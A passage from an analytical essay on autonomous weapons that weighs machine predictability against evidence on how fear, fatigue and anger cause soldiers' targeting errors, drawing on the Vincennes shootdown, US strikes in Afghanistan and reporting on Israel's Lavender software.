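Wood answers part of this objection by pointing out that a commander who sends a patrol into the tunnels cannot list its movements in advance either. He therefore asks whether people can predict what a system will do *given* various inputs. He says they can with a fully determinate program and, to a lesser degree, with soldiers. This is a fair argument for machines that follow simple rules, but a much weaker one for neural networks, whose response to a new input may be unknown to everyone. Even when a weapon follows a simple rule, the commander needs some control over which inputs it receives, as well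 as knowledge of how it responds to them. On a public road, nobody can limit those inputs tightly. Wood thinks it may be acceptable, however, to send an autonomous system to clear an enemy trench within a narrow area and time, because the trench is a purely military position.

A machine's past errors help people predict its behavior only if people have seen those errors. Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* compares two examples. If tests show that a targeting camera may mistake trees for civilians, soldiers can watch for that error in battle. If an infrared sensor mistakes a cluster of warm radiators for people, and this never happened in testing, soldiers have no reason to doubt the machine until the shooting is over. The two errors may be equally frequent, making the machine equally reliable in both cases, but soldiers can prepare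 only for the first. Holland Michel (2021) argues in *Known Unknowns* that autonomous systems will inevitably have some failures that nobody can anticipate.

A system's explanations do not necessarily make it understandable. Wood describes an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which an image-recognition program marked the parts of a photograph that counted as evidence that a dog was a Siberian husky. It then marked the parts that counted as evidence that the dog was a flute, and the two sets of marks looked very similar. An officer who saw only the husky explanation would probably have found it reassuring.

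### Reliable for which task, user and place

Engineers sometimes express reliability as a single number, such as the share of shots in which a rifle does not jam. Wood argues in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* that no such number holds in general, even for a rifle. The same rifle jams more often in a swamp than in a temperate forest, and a sandstorm can make it unreliable within the hour. A trained marine in the desert, who clears sand from the breech, may also get better results than a novice. Wood therefore thinks people should ask whether a weapon is reliable for a given task and user.

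He says the same about predictability. An engineer may be able to state exactly what a complex system will do when a layperson can only guess. In an attack, though, the commander has to predict the outcome, because proportionality depends on what the attacker could expect. The engineer's knowledge helps the driver at the checkpoint only if it reaches the people who post the robot there.

Wood's best example is the anti-radiation missile, which armies use against radar stations and jammers. It generally locks onto the strongest radio source in the area its sensor covers and destroys it. It usually cannot distinguish civilian transmitters from military ones. Suppose a crew fires one towards a town that has an enemy radar and a civilian radio mast, and the mast has the stronger signal. The missile follows its rule exactly and destroys the mast. This is a wrongful engagement, and anyone who knew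 the rule and the strength of the two signals could have predicted it. Wood says that such missiles "predictably misbehave", and he blames the people who negligently used them where they were unsuitable.

He is right that nothing went wrong inside the missile. He also calls it reliable, but by his own standard reliability depends on the task. The missile is very reliable at hitting the strongest transmitter but unreliable at hitting the enemy radar in this town. To predict the strike, the crew must know both the missile's rule and which transmitters will be on when it arrives. An enemy who knows the rule can switch off his radar and leave the civilian mast as the strongest transmitter.

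Wood also claims that a system must be predictable to count as reliable. Holland Michel supposes that the tunnel drone is exceptionally reliable although nobody can foresee its route. This is consistent with Wood's claim, because the drone's users don't care about individual turns and can predict that it will come back with a map. When a weapon chooses its own targets, the individual choices matter because each may kill someone the law protects. A commander might still be able to predict that about one engagement in a hundred will be wrongful, which is useful as long as the figure comes from conditions like those the weapon will face.

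Wood also argues that one cannot directly compare a machine's reliability with a person's, which affects how to read Heller's relational standard. He would instead compare people who use autonomous weapons with people who use other weapons. By his count, one robotic rifleman needs at least a roboticist, a computer scientist and an armaments specialist to keep it working, plus any crew that transports it. These people can also be tired or badly trained, so the robot's advantage over the sentry depends partly on whoever loaded its software and chose its settings.

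### A dog, a landmine and a frightened recruit

Wood compares opaque AI with the dogs that some armies train for combat. A dog's understandability is low because nobody can look into its mind, but its handler can often predict its behavior very well. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his own dog, Buddy, including sniffing for food that might be there and sniffing for food that Buddy knows is there, while a stranger sees only a dog sniffing. An animal psychologist may understand dogs in general better than Wood does and still be worse at predicting Buddy.

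Wood concludes from this that armies should team each AI system with a dedicated handler, and that familiarity matters more in battle than explanations. This is plausible for a machine that works beside its handler in familiar conditions. Unlike a dog, though, a machine can change overnight, because a software update can make it respond differently to a scene that its handler has watched it deal with many times. A handler can also call a dog back, but when no human can intervene after a machine is launched, the handler's knowledge is useful only for deciding whether, where and for how long to let it operate.

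A landmine is about as consistent as a weapon can be, and it is easy to understand why one exploded. If it works properly, it explodes whenever something heavy enough presses on it, so its response to a given input is also easy to predict. But the soldiers who buried it cannot say whether it will kill an enemy soldier next week or a farmer in ten years. It explodes reliably but does not reliably attack only lawful targets. If predictability meant consistency, or even predictable responses to given inputs, the landmine would be one of the most predictable weapons there are. Yet its operational predictability, which is what matters to the people it might kill, is very low.

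A frightened recruit is almost the reverse. He might fire at a car tonight and let the same car pass tomorrow, so his variability is high, and a commander who has never met him can predict very little of what he will do. A sergeant who has served with him for a month may know that he panics when cars approach fast, and can put him on a quieter post or beside someone calmer. If he shoots the lost driver, people will easily understand why afterwards, since they know what fear is like, but that understanding would not have told the sergeant beforehand which car he would fire on. The sergeant can still predict the recruit better than the robot if the robot arrived that afternoon and nobody has tested it on a road like this one.

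## Emotion and fatigue as causes of error in combat

Researchers cannot run controlled experiments in battle to measure how often fear or a sleepless night makes a soldier shoot the wrong person. Instead, they have asked soldiers what they did at war, and have tested soldiers and police officers under milder stress in exercises and on firing ranges. It is hard to separate one cause from another in the soldiers' reports of real combat. Experiments separate causes better, but their participants are not in mortal danger.

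### What American troops reported in Iraq

In August and September 2006, a US Army team surveyed 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines in Iraq. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*, the team also interviewed commanders and held focus groups. Its report for the Army's Surgeon General, *Mental Health Advisory Team (MHAT) IV Operation Iraqi Freedom 05-07* (2006), was the fourth in a series on the mental health of troops in Iraq and the first to cover battlefield ethics.

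About 10 percent of the troops said they had mistreated noncombatants by damaging Iraqi property, or hitting or kicking someone, when it was not necessary. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report this as those with low levels, according to the findings Arkin reproduces. Only 47 percent of soldiers and 38 percent of marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect, and 17 percent of the troops agreed that all noncombatants should count as insurgents.

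The figure of 10 percent may be too low for soldiers. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) gives separate figures for the soldiers in the 2006 survey: 13 percent had damaged property unnecessarily and 6 percent had hit or kicked a noncombatant. A tenth of the troops in the survey admitted to acts of this kind, although an official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings* offered the reassurance that troops who had hostile thoughts "did not act on them".

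The survey is good evidence that a sizeable minority of troops mistreated civilians, since few people would falsely confess to this, and the true share may be higher because some will have kept quiet. It is much weaker evidence about wrongful engagements, because the questions about soldiers' own conduct covered insults, broken property and blows, and a soldier who kicks a man in anger has usually not mistaken him for an enemy fighter. Reports from within units cannot reliably fill this gap, because 45 percent of the soldiers and 60 percent of the marines did not agree that they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent noncombatant.

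The survey also cannot show that anger caused the mistreatment. Soldiers in heavy fighting lose friends and become angry, but they may also meet more civilians and so have more opportunities to mistreat them. The Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health* reports that soldiers who screened positive for mental health problems were twice as likely to hit or kick a noncombatant, but this finding has the same problem.

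Warner and colleagues partly separated these influences in a later survey of 421 soldiers from one brigade in Iraq. Soldiers with symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder had about four times the odds of having mistreated a noncombatant, but the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for combat exposure, depression, rank, age and other factors. After the same adjustment, each extra point on a 45-point scale of combat exposure still raised the odds by about 7 percent, so ten extra points roughly doubled them.

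Only 28 soldiers in that survey admitted mistreatment, so these estimates are imprecise. The calculation also did not include anger, which may be part of how combat leads to misconduct. The paper mentions veterans who describe uncontrollable rage after losing a close member of their team.

### Sleep loss and mental fatigue

Heller argues that exhaustion can lead soldiers to break the law, citing an experiment Rolf Larsen published in 2001. According to Heller, 59 percent of extremely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to follow an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants.

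How much this shows depends on details that Heller leaves out. He does not explain what the officers had told the cadets about the targets, or whether the cadets believed they could kill someone. He also gives no figure for rested cadets, and without one readers cannot tell how many of the 59 percent obeyed because they were tired and how many because an officer ordered them to. If obedience was the main cause, a robot would be no improvement, since it would carry out the same order unless its designers had made it refuse.

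*Prior Mental Fatigue Impairs Marksmanship Decision Performance* (Head, Tenan and colleagues, 2017) gives a clearer comparison, from an experiment with 20 trained American infantrymen firing live ammunition. On one day, each soldier spent 49 minutes pressing a button whenever a digit other than 3 appeared on a screen, which is dull but requires constant attention. On another day, he spent 49 minutes watching a documentary about trains. After each session he went to a firing range, where silhouettes popped up for 0.6 seconds at 25, 50 or 100 metres. He had to shoot if two white lines on the silhouette formed a T, and hold fire if one line was tilted.

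The soldiers' rate of decision errors was 32 percent after the film and 48 percent after the tiring task. Their shots were as accurate as before, so fatigue affected their choice of targets and not their aim. Each soldier did both sessions in random order, so differences between people cannot explain the result.

Heller overstates the effect, writing that the error rate in this experiment "more than doubled" when it rose by half. He also mentions another study in which a 49-minute task made soldiers 16 percent more likely to shoot wrongly. Head and colleagues found a difference of 16 percentage points, also after 49 minutes, so he may have counted one experiment twice.

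The soldiers on the range also got used to firing, because eight of every ten silhouettes were ones they should shoot. Head and colleagues explain that people in such tasks often see that they should hold fire but cannot stop a movement they have already begun. At a checkpoint, by contrast, nearly every car is harmless, and the sentry is used to letting cars pass. Mental fatigue might make him slow to react to a real attack, but it is not clear that it would make him shoot more lost drivers.

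Head and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that was closer to sentry duty. Participants spent three hours at a simulated guard post, telling friends from foes, and those given caffeine made fewer errors than those given a placebo. This suggests that fatigue causes such errors and that an army can prevent some of them by giving soldiers caffeine.

A review, *The impact of sleep deprivation on decision making* (2000), concluded that short-term sleep loss does not affect complex tasks that people can solve by rules and logic, but does impair decisions that require them to handle something unexpected or revise a plan. Sleep Education's *Sleep Deprivation Impairs Troops’ Moral Decision-making Ability* (2010) describes a study of 71 Norwegian officer cadets, who were more likely to go "by the book" in difficult moral decisions when short of sleep.

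The University of Texas at Austin's *Sleep Deprivation Negatively Affects Split-Second Decision Making, Study Shows* (2009) reports a similar shift among 49 cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The cadets sorted items into categories, a task in which quick gut feeling works better than conscious rules. On a second attempt, the rested cadets' accuracy rose from 74 to 78.3 percent, while that of the sleep-deprived cadets fell by 2.4 percent. The researchers found that moderate sleep loss made some people abandon the fast, more accurate strategy for a slower one based on rules. This contrasts with Heller's view that quick, intuitive thinking is a main source of soldiers' errors.

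These results support the case for machines less directly than they seem to. A sentry's main advantage over a machine at the checkpoint is that he can make sense of a scene nobody planned for, and he seems to lose some of this ability when he has not slept. Fatigue brings him closer to a machine that only follows rules, but it doesn't make the machine any better at handling the unexpected.

The effects in these laboratory tests are fairly small, and it is uncertain how large they become in a real crisis. Washington State University's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* points out that investigators partly blamed sleep-deprived operators for the Chernobyl meltdown, the grounding of the Exxon Valdez and the Challenger explosion, while laboratory tests of decision-making had shown little effect from sleep loss. The tests may be too simple to reveal the damage. Investigators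 may also blame tiredness too readily, since many tired crews work through the night without an accident.

### Fear, stress and anger

Harris Lieberman and his colleagues studied troops under conditions closer to war. Heller recounts that they put experienced Army Rangers and Navy SEALs, two elite American forces, through simulated combat with little sleep, extreme weather, hard physical work and verbal abuse from superiors. The men did substantially worse on tests of vigilance, reaction time, logical reasoning and memory. The researchers judged the decline greater than the effect of being drunk or taking sedatives.

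This is strong evidence that even selected and experienced soldiers think less well under such conditions. But the soldiers endured all these conditions at once, so the results cannot show how much of the decline came from stress rather than cold or lack of sleep. The researchers also tested only the abilities a soldier needs to choose a target, and did not test the choice itself.

In an experiment published in 2012, Arne Nieuwenhuys and his colleagues had police officers decide at once whether to shoot suspects who either had a gun or were trying to surrender. Heller reports that anxiety almost doubled the share of wrong responses, to nearly 20 percent, so that anxious officers shot about one surrendering suspect in five. That would mean calmer officers still shot roughly one in ten.

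Surrender is a good test of the argument about autonomous weapons, because a frightened opponent may misread the gesture. But police officers are imperfect substitutes for soldiers, because an officer usually may shoot only someone who poses a threat, while a soldier may lawfully shoot an enemy combatant who poses none at that moment. The officers' fear was probably also milder. *Factors Influencing Marksmanship in Police Officers* describes a typical set-up in which participants in the low-threat condition shoot at a dummy or at an instructor who doesn't shoot back, and in the high-threat condition the instructor returns fire and causes them some pain.

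In 2018, Katherine Gamble and her colleagues tested active-duty infantry on a realistic course. Heller writes that under high stress the soldiers shot at more targets, both friends and foes. This means that they needed less evidence before firing, which is a bias towards shooting in the terms of the error formula. If stress had only confused them, one would expect them to shoot at more friends but fewer enemies.

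The researchers attributed this bias to self-preservation, so a remotely operated gun might reduce it as much as an autonomous robot would. Fear can also affect aim. Heller cites an experiment in which high anxiety lowered the shooting accuracy of experienced infantrymen by 20 to 40 percent.

Biggs, Hamilton and colleagues (2021), in *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing upon an unarmed person*, followed 24 people through a military course in close combat. At the start of the course, each trainee cleared a building where role players acted as an armed enemy, an unarmed aggressive person and an unarmed passive person. Six trainees shot the unarmed aggressive person and two shot the passive one.

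Later in the course, the trainees fought each other in pairs with painful non-lethal rounds. On average, 69 rounds hit each person, and the concentration of cortisol, a stress hormone, in their saliva rose about sixfold. Asked immediately afterwards, they underestimated the length of the 28-minute exercise by about 13 minutes and the number of hits they had taken by about 43. People who lose track of this much under fire could plausibly also fail to notice that someone's hands are empty.

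The evidence on anger is less direct. Heller cites reviews of psychological research which conclude that angry people pay less attention to their surroundings, ignore new information and take more risks. Someone angered by one event can also blame people who had nothing to do with it. This would explain why a sentry whose friend died last week might be harsher towards a driver tonight, and it fits the 2006 survey. But the survey cannot separate the effects of anger from those of heavy fighting, and Heller describes no experiment in which angry soldiers had to decide whether to shoot.

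Stress and fear probably lead trained people to shoot more readily, since different researchers found this in experiments with infantry and with police. The size of the effect in war is unknown. Fear of death is stronger than fear of a painful pellet, but soldiers also have comrades, orders and cover that people in an experiment may lack. Heller also chose his studies to show that soldiers decide badly, so those studies may not be typical. Samples in this kind of research are often small. A Polish pilot study of shooting skill, *Cognitive Flexibility Predicts Live-Fire Rifle Marksmanship in Airborne Cadets*, tested 20 cadets in 2025, the same number of people as Head and colleagues tested.

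### The shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655

The USS Vincennes disaster is the best-known example of a crew misjudging a target under stress. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf in July 1988 when an aircraft approached. The captain tentatively judged it hostile. The crew considered more than once that it might be civilian, but the ship fired, killing all 290 people on the airliner.

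The operators believed the aircraft was descending, although Aegis, the ship's combat system, correctly showed it climbing. Their mistake mattered because an aircraft descending towards a warship looks like an attacker, whereas an airliner that has just taken off climbs.

Arkin blames this partly on scenario fulfilment, while Heller uses the disaster in different passages to illustrate two failings. The first is confirmation bias, with the captain giving too little weight to evidence against his first guess. The second is undertrust, in which people rely too little on a machine that is right. The remedies would differ, since a captain with confirmation bias needs someone to challenge his guess, while operators who distrust their display need better reasons to believe it.

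It is also uncertain how much the crew's emotions contributed. Heller describes an experiment in which trained naval officers judged the threat from approaching aircraft in six simulated scenarios of 18 minutes each. Much like the crew of the Vincennes, they relied on radar signals, flight schedules, radio messages, and changes in height and speed. The officers gave more weight to information that supported their conclusion and remembered more of it, even though they were in no physical danger. Experienced officers did this as much as novices.

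In another experiment, operators of Patriot air-defence missiles made more errors when misleading information about an aircraft appeared early in its track. This suggests that people can distort information to fit what they expect even when they are sitting safely at a screen. Fear may have made this worse aboard the Vincennes, but one disaster is not enough evidence to tell how much.

The disaster supports the case for machines in one respect, because a program that took the aircraft's height directly from the radar would not have misread it. But the height alone did not prove that the aircraft was civilian. Whether an autonomous weapon would have held its fire depends on what other information it received and how people had programmed it to weigh that information.

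### What commanders can foresee

Many of these errors have known causes and are biased in predictable ways. Frightened soldiers shoot more readily, and operators give too much weight to the first information they receive. In an experiment that Heller cites, American military cadets had to decide quickly whether to shoot men holding either guns or tools. They mistook tools for guns more often after seeing a picture of a Middle Eastern man in traditional clothing. A commander who knows this can expect a sentry to misjudge some drivers more often than others.

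Commanders can also tell which units are at greatest risk. In the brigade Warner and colleagues surveyed, all 28 soldiers who admitted mistreating noncombatants had been exposed to combat. Soldiers often show warning signs before they do serious harm. The brigade's ethics training listed cursing, destroying property for no reason and killing animals as signs a leader should act on.

An individual soldier's behavior is much harder to predict. Of the 367 soldiers in the same survey who reported some exposure to combat, more than 90 percent did not admit any mistreatment. A commander who withdrew every soldier who had seen combat would have hardly anyone left. Testing individuals may help somewhat. In the close-combat course, trainees who shot an unarmed person at the start later tended to misjudge more of what happened under fire, and Biggs and colleagues suggest that instructors could use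 such tests to find people who are not ready for the field.

Human unpredictability is only partly a reason to use machines, because armies can prevent some errors by relieving tired sentries early or pulling a platoon out of the line after it has lost someone. They do not always take such measures. A chapter in *Performance Under Stress* criticises official documents for hardly mentioning fatigue, as if sleep loss were inevitable in war, and compares this attitude to sending troops to fight without ammunition.

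### Whether training helps

Sharkey's proposal for better ethical training starts with finding out where and when soldiers' ethical reasoning fails. The US Army tried something similar in Iraq after a 2007 survey showed that misconduct was about as common as the year before. One division's commanding general ordered ethics training for all his soldiers in the middle of a 15-month deployment.

The training sessions Warner and colleagues describe lasted 60 to 90 minutes. Leaders showed small groups of their own soldiers short clips from films such as *Platoon* and *Black Hawk Down*, then discussed them using a script. In one clip, soldiers have to work out whether a child is an enemy fighter. The researchers compared a survey of 397 soldiers from one brigade before the training with their own survey of 421 soldiers from the same brigade about three months after it.

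| Reported by soldiers | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged private property unnecessarily | 13.6% | 5.0% |
| Hit or kicked a noncombatant unnecessarily | 6.1% | 3.3% |
| Saw a unit member mistreat a noncombatant | 8.6% | 2.9% |
| Would report a unit member for mistreating a noncombatant | 36.0% | 58.9% |

Chance could explain the fall in hitting and kicking, but probably not the other changes. The training may still not have caused them, because the researchers could not randomly assign some soldiers to go without it. Soldiers whose own commander had just lectured them also knew which answers he wanted, though the survey was anonymous. But the soldiers surveyed after the training had seen more of several kinds of combat, and troops across Iraq tended to behave worse the longer they stayed, so one would have expected misconduct to rise. Overall, the results are reasonably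 good evidence that an hour or so of serious discussion can reduce mistreatment, at least for a few months.

Heller's evidence against training concerns split-second judgments. The US Army examined techniques such as making soldiers consider the opposite of what they are about to decide, and concluded that these replace intuition with analysis, which soldiers in combat often have no time for. According to a Canadian review, telling people about their biases does not reliably help, and holding them accountable reduces bias but does not eliminate it. Other research suggests that people who try to suppress an emotion remember less and may feel the emotion more strongly.

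Both findings can be true because one concerns deliberate mistreatment and the other concerns mistakes. A soldier who wrecks a family's kitchen knows what he is doing, and training can change what he and his friends consider acceptable. But an hour of discussion about ethics probably won't help a sentry tell a lost driver from a bomber, or make him slower to fire. The Iraq study therefore supports Sharkey on deliberate mistreatment but barely bears on mistaken engagements, which are a large part of what autonomous weapons are supposed to prevent.

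The close-combat course is more relevant to such mistakes. After fighting each other with painful rounds, the trainees were less likely to shoot an unarmed person than at the start. Biggs and colleagues call their findings preliminary. There were only 24 trainees, and they were taking a similar test for the second time, so some may have learned what to expect. The researchers also cite earlier work showing that practice alone does not improve decisions under high anxiety, so if training can help a frightened sentry judge better, it probably has to expose him to fear.

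Heller's one exception to his pessimism is that people make better decisions when someone changes the situation in which they decide, as when a cafeteria puts healthy food first. He thinks armies cannot use this because they cannot choose the situations their soldiers meet in combat. That may be true of an ambush, but an army controls much about a checkpoint, including how long a sentry stands there and how far up the road the warning sign is. Moving the sign 100 metres further out would give the sentry about nine more seconds to judge a car approaching at 40 kilometres an hour.

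## What removing emotion would change

Moving the warning sign gives a frightened sentry more time but does not reduce his fear. If an army could also remove emotion, so that attackers felt no fear, anger or pity, some civilians who now die in war would live. How many depends on why attackers kill civilians, and there are at least four reasons.

In a *crime of passion*, a soldier knows that the law protects his victim and attacks anyway, out of anger, hatred or a wish for revenge. The sentry shoots the driver to avenge his friend's death. In a case of *mistaken identity*, the sentry shoots because he sincerely believes the driver is a bomber. Civilians also die as *lawful side effects*, when a commander attacks a military target and accepts nearby civilian deaths that the rule of proportionality allows. Governments and commanders sometimes make killing civilians a *policy*, either by ordering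 it or by setting rules so loose that it is bound to happen.

Without emotion, crimes of passion and some mistakes would almost disappear. The number of deaths that commanders accept as side effects would hardly change, because an officer can calmly decide that killing an enemy general justifies killing six of his neighbours. Soldiers can also carry out a policy of killing civilians without anger, simply by obeying orders.

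### Mistaken identity

The best figures on these causes come from American operations. *Redefining Human Control* (2018), Larry Lewis's study for the military operations research organisation CNA, found that misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. Troops mistook civilians for enemies about as often as they hit civilians who were near a real target, though people often assume that being near a target is the usual cause. Heller also cites a higher estimate by the legal scholar Gregory McNeal, who attributed 70 percent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq to misidentification.

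Neither estimate separates out crimes of passion, and a soldier who kills out of anger has every reason to report the killing as a mistake. In *Autonomous weapons as a solution to war crimes?*, a paper for the campaign group Article 36, Dawes (2022) claims that the great majority of harm to civilians comes from side effects, mistakes and harms that armies have come to treat as normal, but gives no figures. The American shares also come from an army that broadly tries to obey the law. Heller points to a list of 20 places where attackers were deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year, and in such wars policy probably accounts for a far larger share of the deaths.

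Some of Lewis's cases fit the argument about fear quite well. In May 2011, American soldiers at an observation post in Kunar province saw four people digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. Insurgents had attacked the soldiers every day for a week, and one of the four seemed to have a weapon slung over her back. The soldiers attacked, killing a girl and wounding four others, all aged 6 to 17. The girls had been cutting grass for their animals with metal sickles. They were carrying the grass in their headscarves, so the soldiers had taken them for men. Calmer soldiers might have watched for longer, though a sickle could also fool software that looks for the outline of a weapon.

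In February 2010, the crew of a Predator drone followed a small convoy in Uruzgan province for about three and a half hours. Analysts studying the video told the crew they could see children, but nobody told the American troops on the ground, who believed the convoy was about to attack them. Helicopters fired on the vehicles and caused 23 civilian casualties. Even a perfectly calm ground commander would not have known about the children.

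Missing information also led to the attack on a hospital in Kunduz, in northern Afghanistan. On 3 October 2015, an American gunship fired on the hospital, run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and killed 42 people. According to the US military's investigation, the crew meant to hit a building a few hundred metres away that Taliban fighters had seized. They had taken off in a hurry, without a full briefing or the list of protected sites, which included the hospital. When their coordinates led them to an open field, they chose a large building nearby that seemed to match the description. The American commander in Afghanistan said fatigue had contributed. It may well have, but a rested crew or a robot with the same description and no list could have chosen the same building.

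On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Kabul, a drone strike killed 10 civilians. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) describes two familiar errors: the military mistook an aid worker for an Islamic State fighter, and did not see children who were outside the frame of the drone's video. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members at the airport, and the people following the aid worker's car believed another attack was imminent. The Air Force's inspector general blamed confirmation bias, among other things. *Benchmarks for Reducing Civilian Harm in Armed Conflict* (Marguiles, 2025) notes that he also found that a lack of high-resolution video had played a role. Fear of a second bombing may have made an innocent errand look suspicious, but calmer observers would still not have seen the children outside the frame.

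Strikes can also go wrong for reasons that have little to do with the attacker's emotions. *Mistakes in War* (2024) covers American counterterrorism strikes in which a hidden store of explosives blew up or a civilian entered the area after the weapon was on its way.

A rough calculation can indicate how many civilian casualties removing emotion might prevent. In the police experiment that Heller cites, anxiety almost doubled the share of wrong decisions. If emotion also doubled the casualties from mistaken identity in Afghanistan, removing it would have prevented half of them, or a quarter of all civilian casualties caused by US forces there. If emotion raised them only by half, as mental fatigue raised errors on the firing range, removing it would have prevented a third of them, or about a sixth of the total. Preventing crimes of passion would save additional people, though nobody knows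 how many. But the calculation assumes that emotion affected every mistaken attack as strongly as it affected those police officers, and the Uruzgan and Kunduz cases make that doubtful.

American forces achieved part of this benefit while people still made the decisions. As the insurgency in Iraq grew, most of the civilians they harmed were on roads, at checkpoints or near convoys. New guidance and tactics in 2005 reduced the numbers. In Afghanistan from 2009, General Stanley McChrystal had planners study normal life in an area before an operation and place snipers in advance, so that troops would need artillery and bombs less often. Civilian casualties fell, apparently without more losses among the troops or less success in their missions. CNA attributes much of this to soldiers having fewer decisions to make in the heat of the moment. That supports Heller's view that people choose targets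 better before a battle than during it, but it also shows that an army can make decisions earlier and still leave the final one to a person.

### Crimes of dispassion

Some of the worst killing in history was calm and well organised. In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Renic and Schwarz accept that soldiers commit atrocities out of rage and fear. They argue that autonomous weapons would prevent such atrocities but make cold, systematic killing more likely.

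The article begins with what such killing does to its victims. A system sorts people into categories and then treats everyone in a category alike, so an individual has no chance to show that he is harmless. In the Boer War, British columns swept the country to flush out guerrillas and measured success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded. In Vietnam, the Pentagon under Robert McNamara measured progress by counting enemy dead. This pressured soldiers to kill as many suspected enemies as possible, and many soldiers suspected anyone in loose black clothing. The article also discusses the Nazi camps, where coloured triangles marked each prisoner's category.

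Systematic killing also changes the people who carry it out. To explain this, Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who named three conditions that weaken moral restraint. *Authorisation* means someone in authority orders or approves the violence, so the people below stop asking whether it is right. *Routinisation* breaks the killing down into small technical tasks, so people rarely have to make a decision. *Dehumanisation* makes the victims seem less than human. Renic and Schwarz find traces of all three in the American drone programme. Barack Obama later said that the programme's machinery had started "becoming too easy" and that he had to impose reforms to remind everyone that it wasn't target practice.

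They argue that autonomous weapons would strengthen each condition. Operators would defer to a computer they don't fully understand, much as they would to a superior. The work would be divided among so many designers, programmers and operators that none would feel responsible for a death. And the software would recognise people only as patterns in data. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026) develops the same argument in Kelman's terms and adds the danger of moral deskilling, in which people who no longer make moral decisions lose the ability to make them well.

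History refutes the idea that attackers without passion will be humane. In support, Dawes cites research that found no personality trait separating Holocaust perpetrators from millions of people who never hurt anyone. If ordinary people commit atrocities because of the organisation they belong to, replacing them with machines leaves the organisation in place. In the error formula, a murderous policy is a bias, and soldiers who hesitate, look away or refuse add variability. Machines would remove that variability and carry out the policy more completely.

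The history is weaker evidence that autonomous weapons would create such policies. People did the killing in all of these cases, and in most of them they had no computers to defer to. Hatred was also present in many of the cases, and Kelman himself thought it a substantial part of mass killing, though not its main cause. Sorting people into categories does not by itself make violence criminal, since the law of war also separates combatants from civilians. Renic and Schwarz acknowledge that some systematic violence is unproblematic, and they deny that autonomous weapons are morally close to genocide. Their argument is strongest as a warning about what a government could do with such weapons if it already wanted to kill people the law protects, or did not much care whether it killed them.

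### Lavender

The Israeli targeting software Lavender is a more recent test, although people approved the attacks. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Guardian published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with it during the war in Gaza. They said Lavender scored people by how likely they were to be militants and at one stage listed about 37,000 men. They also said a check of a sample had found an error rate of about 10 percent. Some of the officers said they spent only about 20 seconds on a name before approving an attack, mostly to check that the target was male.

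One officer told the Guardian that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is Arkin's point that a robot has no friend to avenge. "The machine did it coldly," the officer also said. "And that made it easier." He found killing easier because a machine had picked the target, which is what Renic and Schwarz fear.

The officers also said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a single low-ranking militant. At an error rate of 10 percent, an average of one in ten such strikes would be aimed at a man who did not belong on the list. At a limit of 15, the same ten strikes could kill up to 150 bystanders within the rules. The true number may have been much lower, because a strike could kill fewer people than the limit allowed, but the limit could matter far more than the software's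 mistakes. People set that limit just after Hamas had killed about 1,200 people in Israel. Even if an army removed emotion from the choice of each target, anger could still influence how many bystanders commanders were willing to kill.

The Israeli military rejected this account, describing Lavender as only a database. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants, that analysts must examine each target independently, and that officers assess the expected civilian harm for every strike. The intelligence officers spoke anonymously, and outsiders cannot check the error rate or how typical the 20 seconds were. If the accounts are accurate, they are good evidence for routinisation, but not that the software picked worse targets than people would have, because that depends on how often analysts made mistakes without it. Heller finds Israel's reliance on such systems worrying but likewise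 calls it an empirical question whether they help soldiers or cloud their judgement.

Hurried approval also happens outside Israel. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, cite a Bloomberg report on the American targeting programme Project Maven, in which a person could sign off on as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. An operator working at this speed has hardly any time for doubt or pity, though they may also feel no fear or anger.

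### Emotion as restraint

Pity can save people whom the law does not protect. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes hiding with his sniper team above an Afghan village in 2004. A girl of about five or six walked a long loop around them with some goats, and the soldiers later realised she had been reporting their position to the Taliban by radio. Fighters soon arrived and there was a gunfight, but nobody on the team had suggested shooting the girl. Scharre thinks the law would have allowed it, because she was taking part in the fighting, and that a robot built to attack every lawful target would have killed her.

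A programmer could prevent this by adding a rule never to attack a small child. The robot would then spare her without feeling anything, provided it could tell how old she was. But someone would have to think of that rule, and every similar one, beforehand, whereas Scharre's team needed no instructions. The helicopter pilots in the Uruzgan attack similarly stopped firing when they saw people in brightly coloured clothes running from the vehicles and realised that they might be women. Whether the pilots felt horror or simply recognised the clothes, they acted on something nobody had told them to look for.

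Many soldiers may also be reluctant to kill at all. The American army historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed after the Second World War that only 15 to 25 percent of the men in combat had fired at the enemy, but later historians found no good evidence that he had ever collected such statistics. Arkin cites these figures in his work on robots. An army that wants its soldiers to fight will see such low rates as a failing, but they could equally show that most men were unwilling to kill a stranger. Even if Marshall was right, a man who doesn't shoot may be keeping his head down or may have no target in sight, so we can't tell from the figures whether men held their fire out of mercy or fear.

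Fear limits violence. In *Will Fearless and Tireless Robots Lead to More Terrifying Wars?*, Salinas (2024), an American officer who led soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan, points out that human units usually retreat or surrender long before they lose the ability to fight. Machines would keep attacking past the burning wrecks of other machines until their programming made them stop. In a town, a fight to the last machine could also be much worse for the people who live there.

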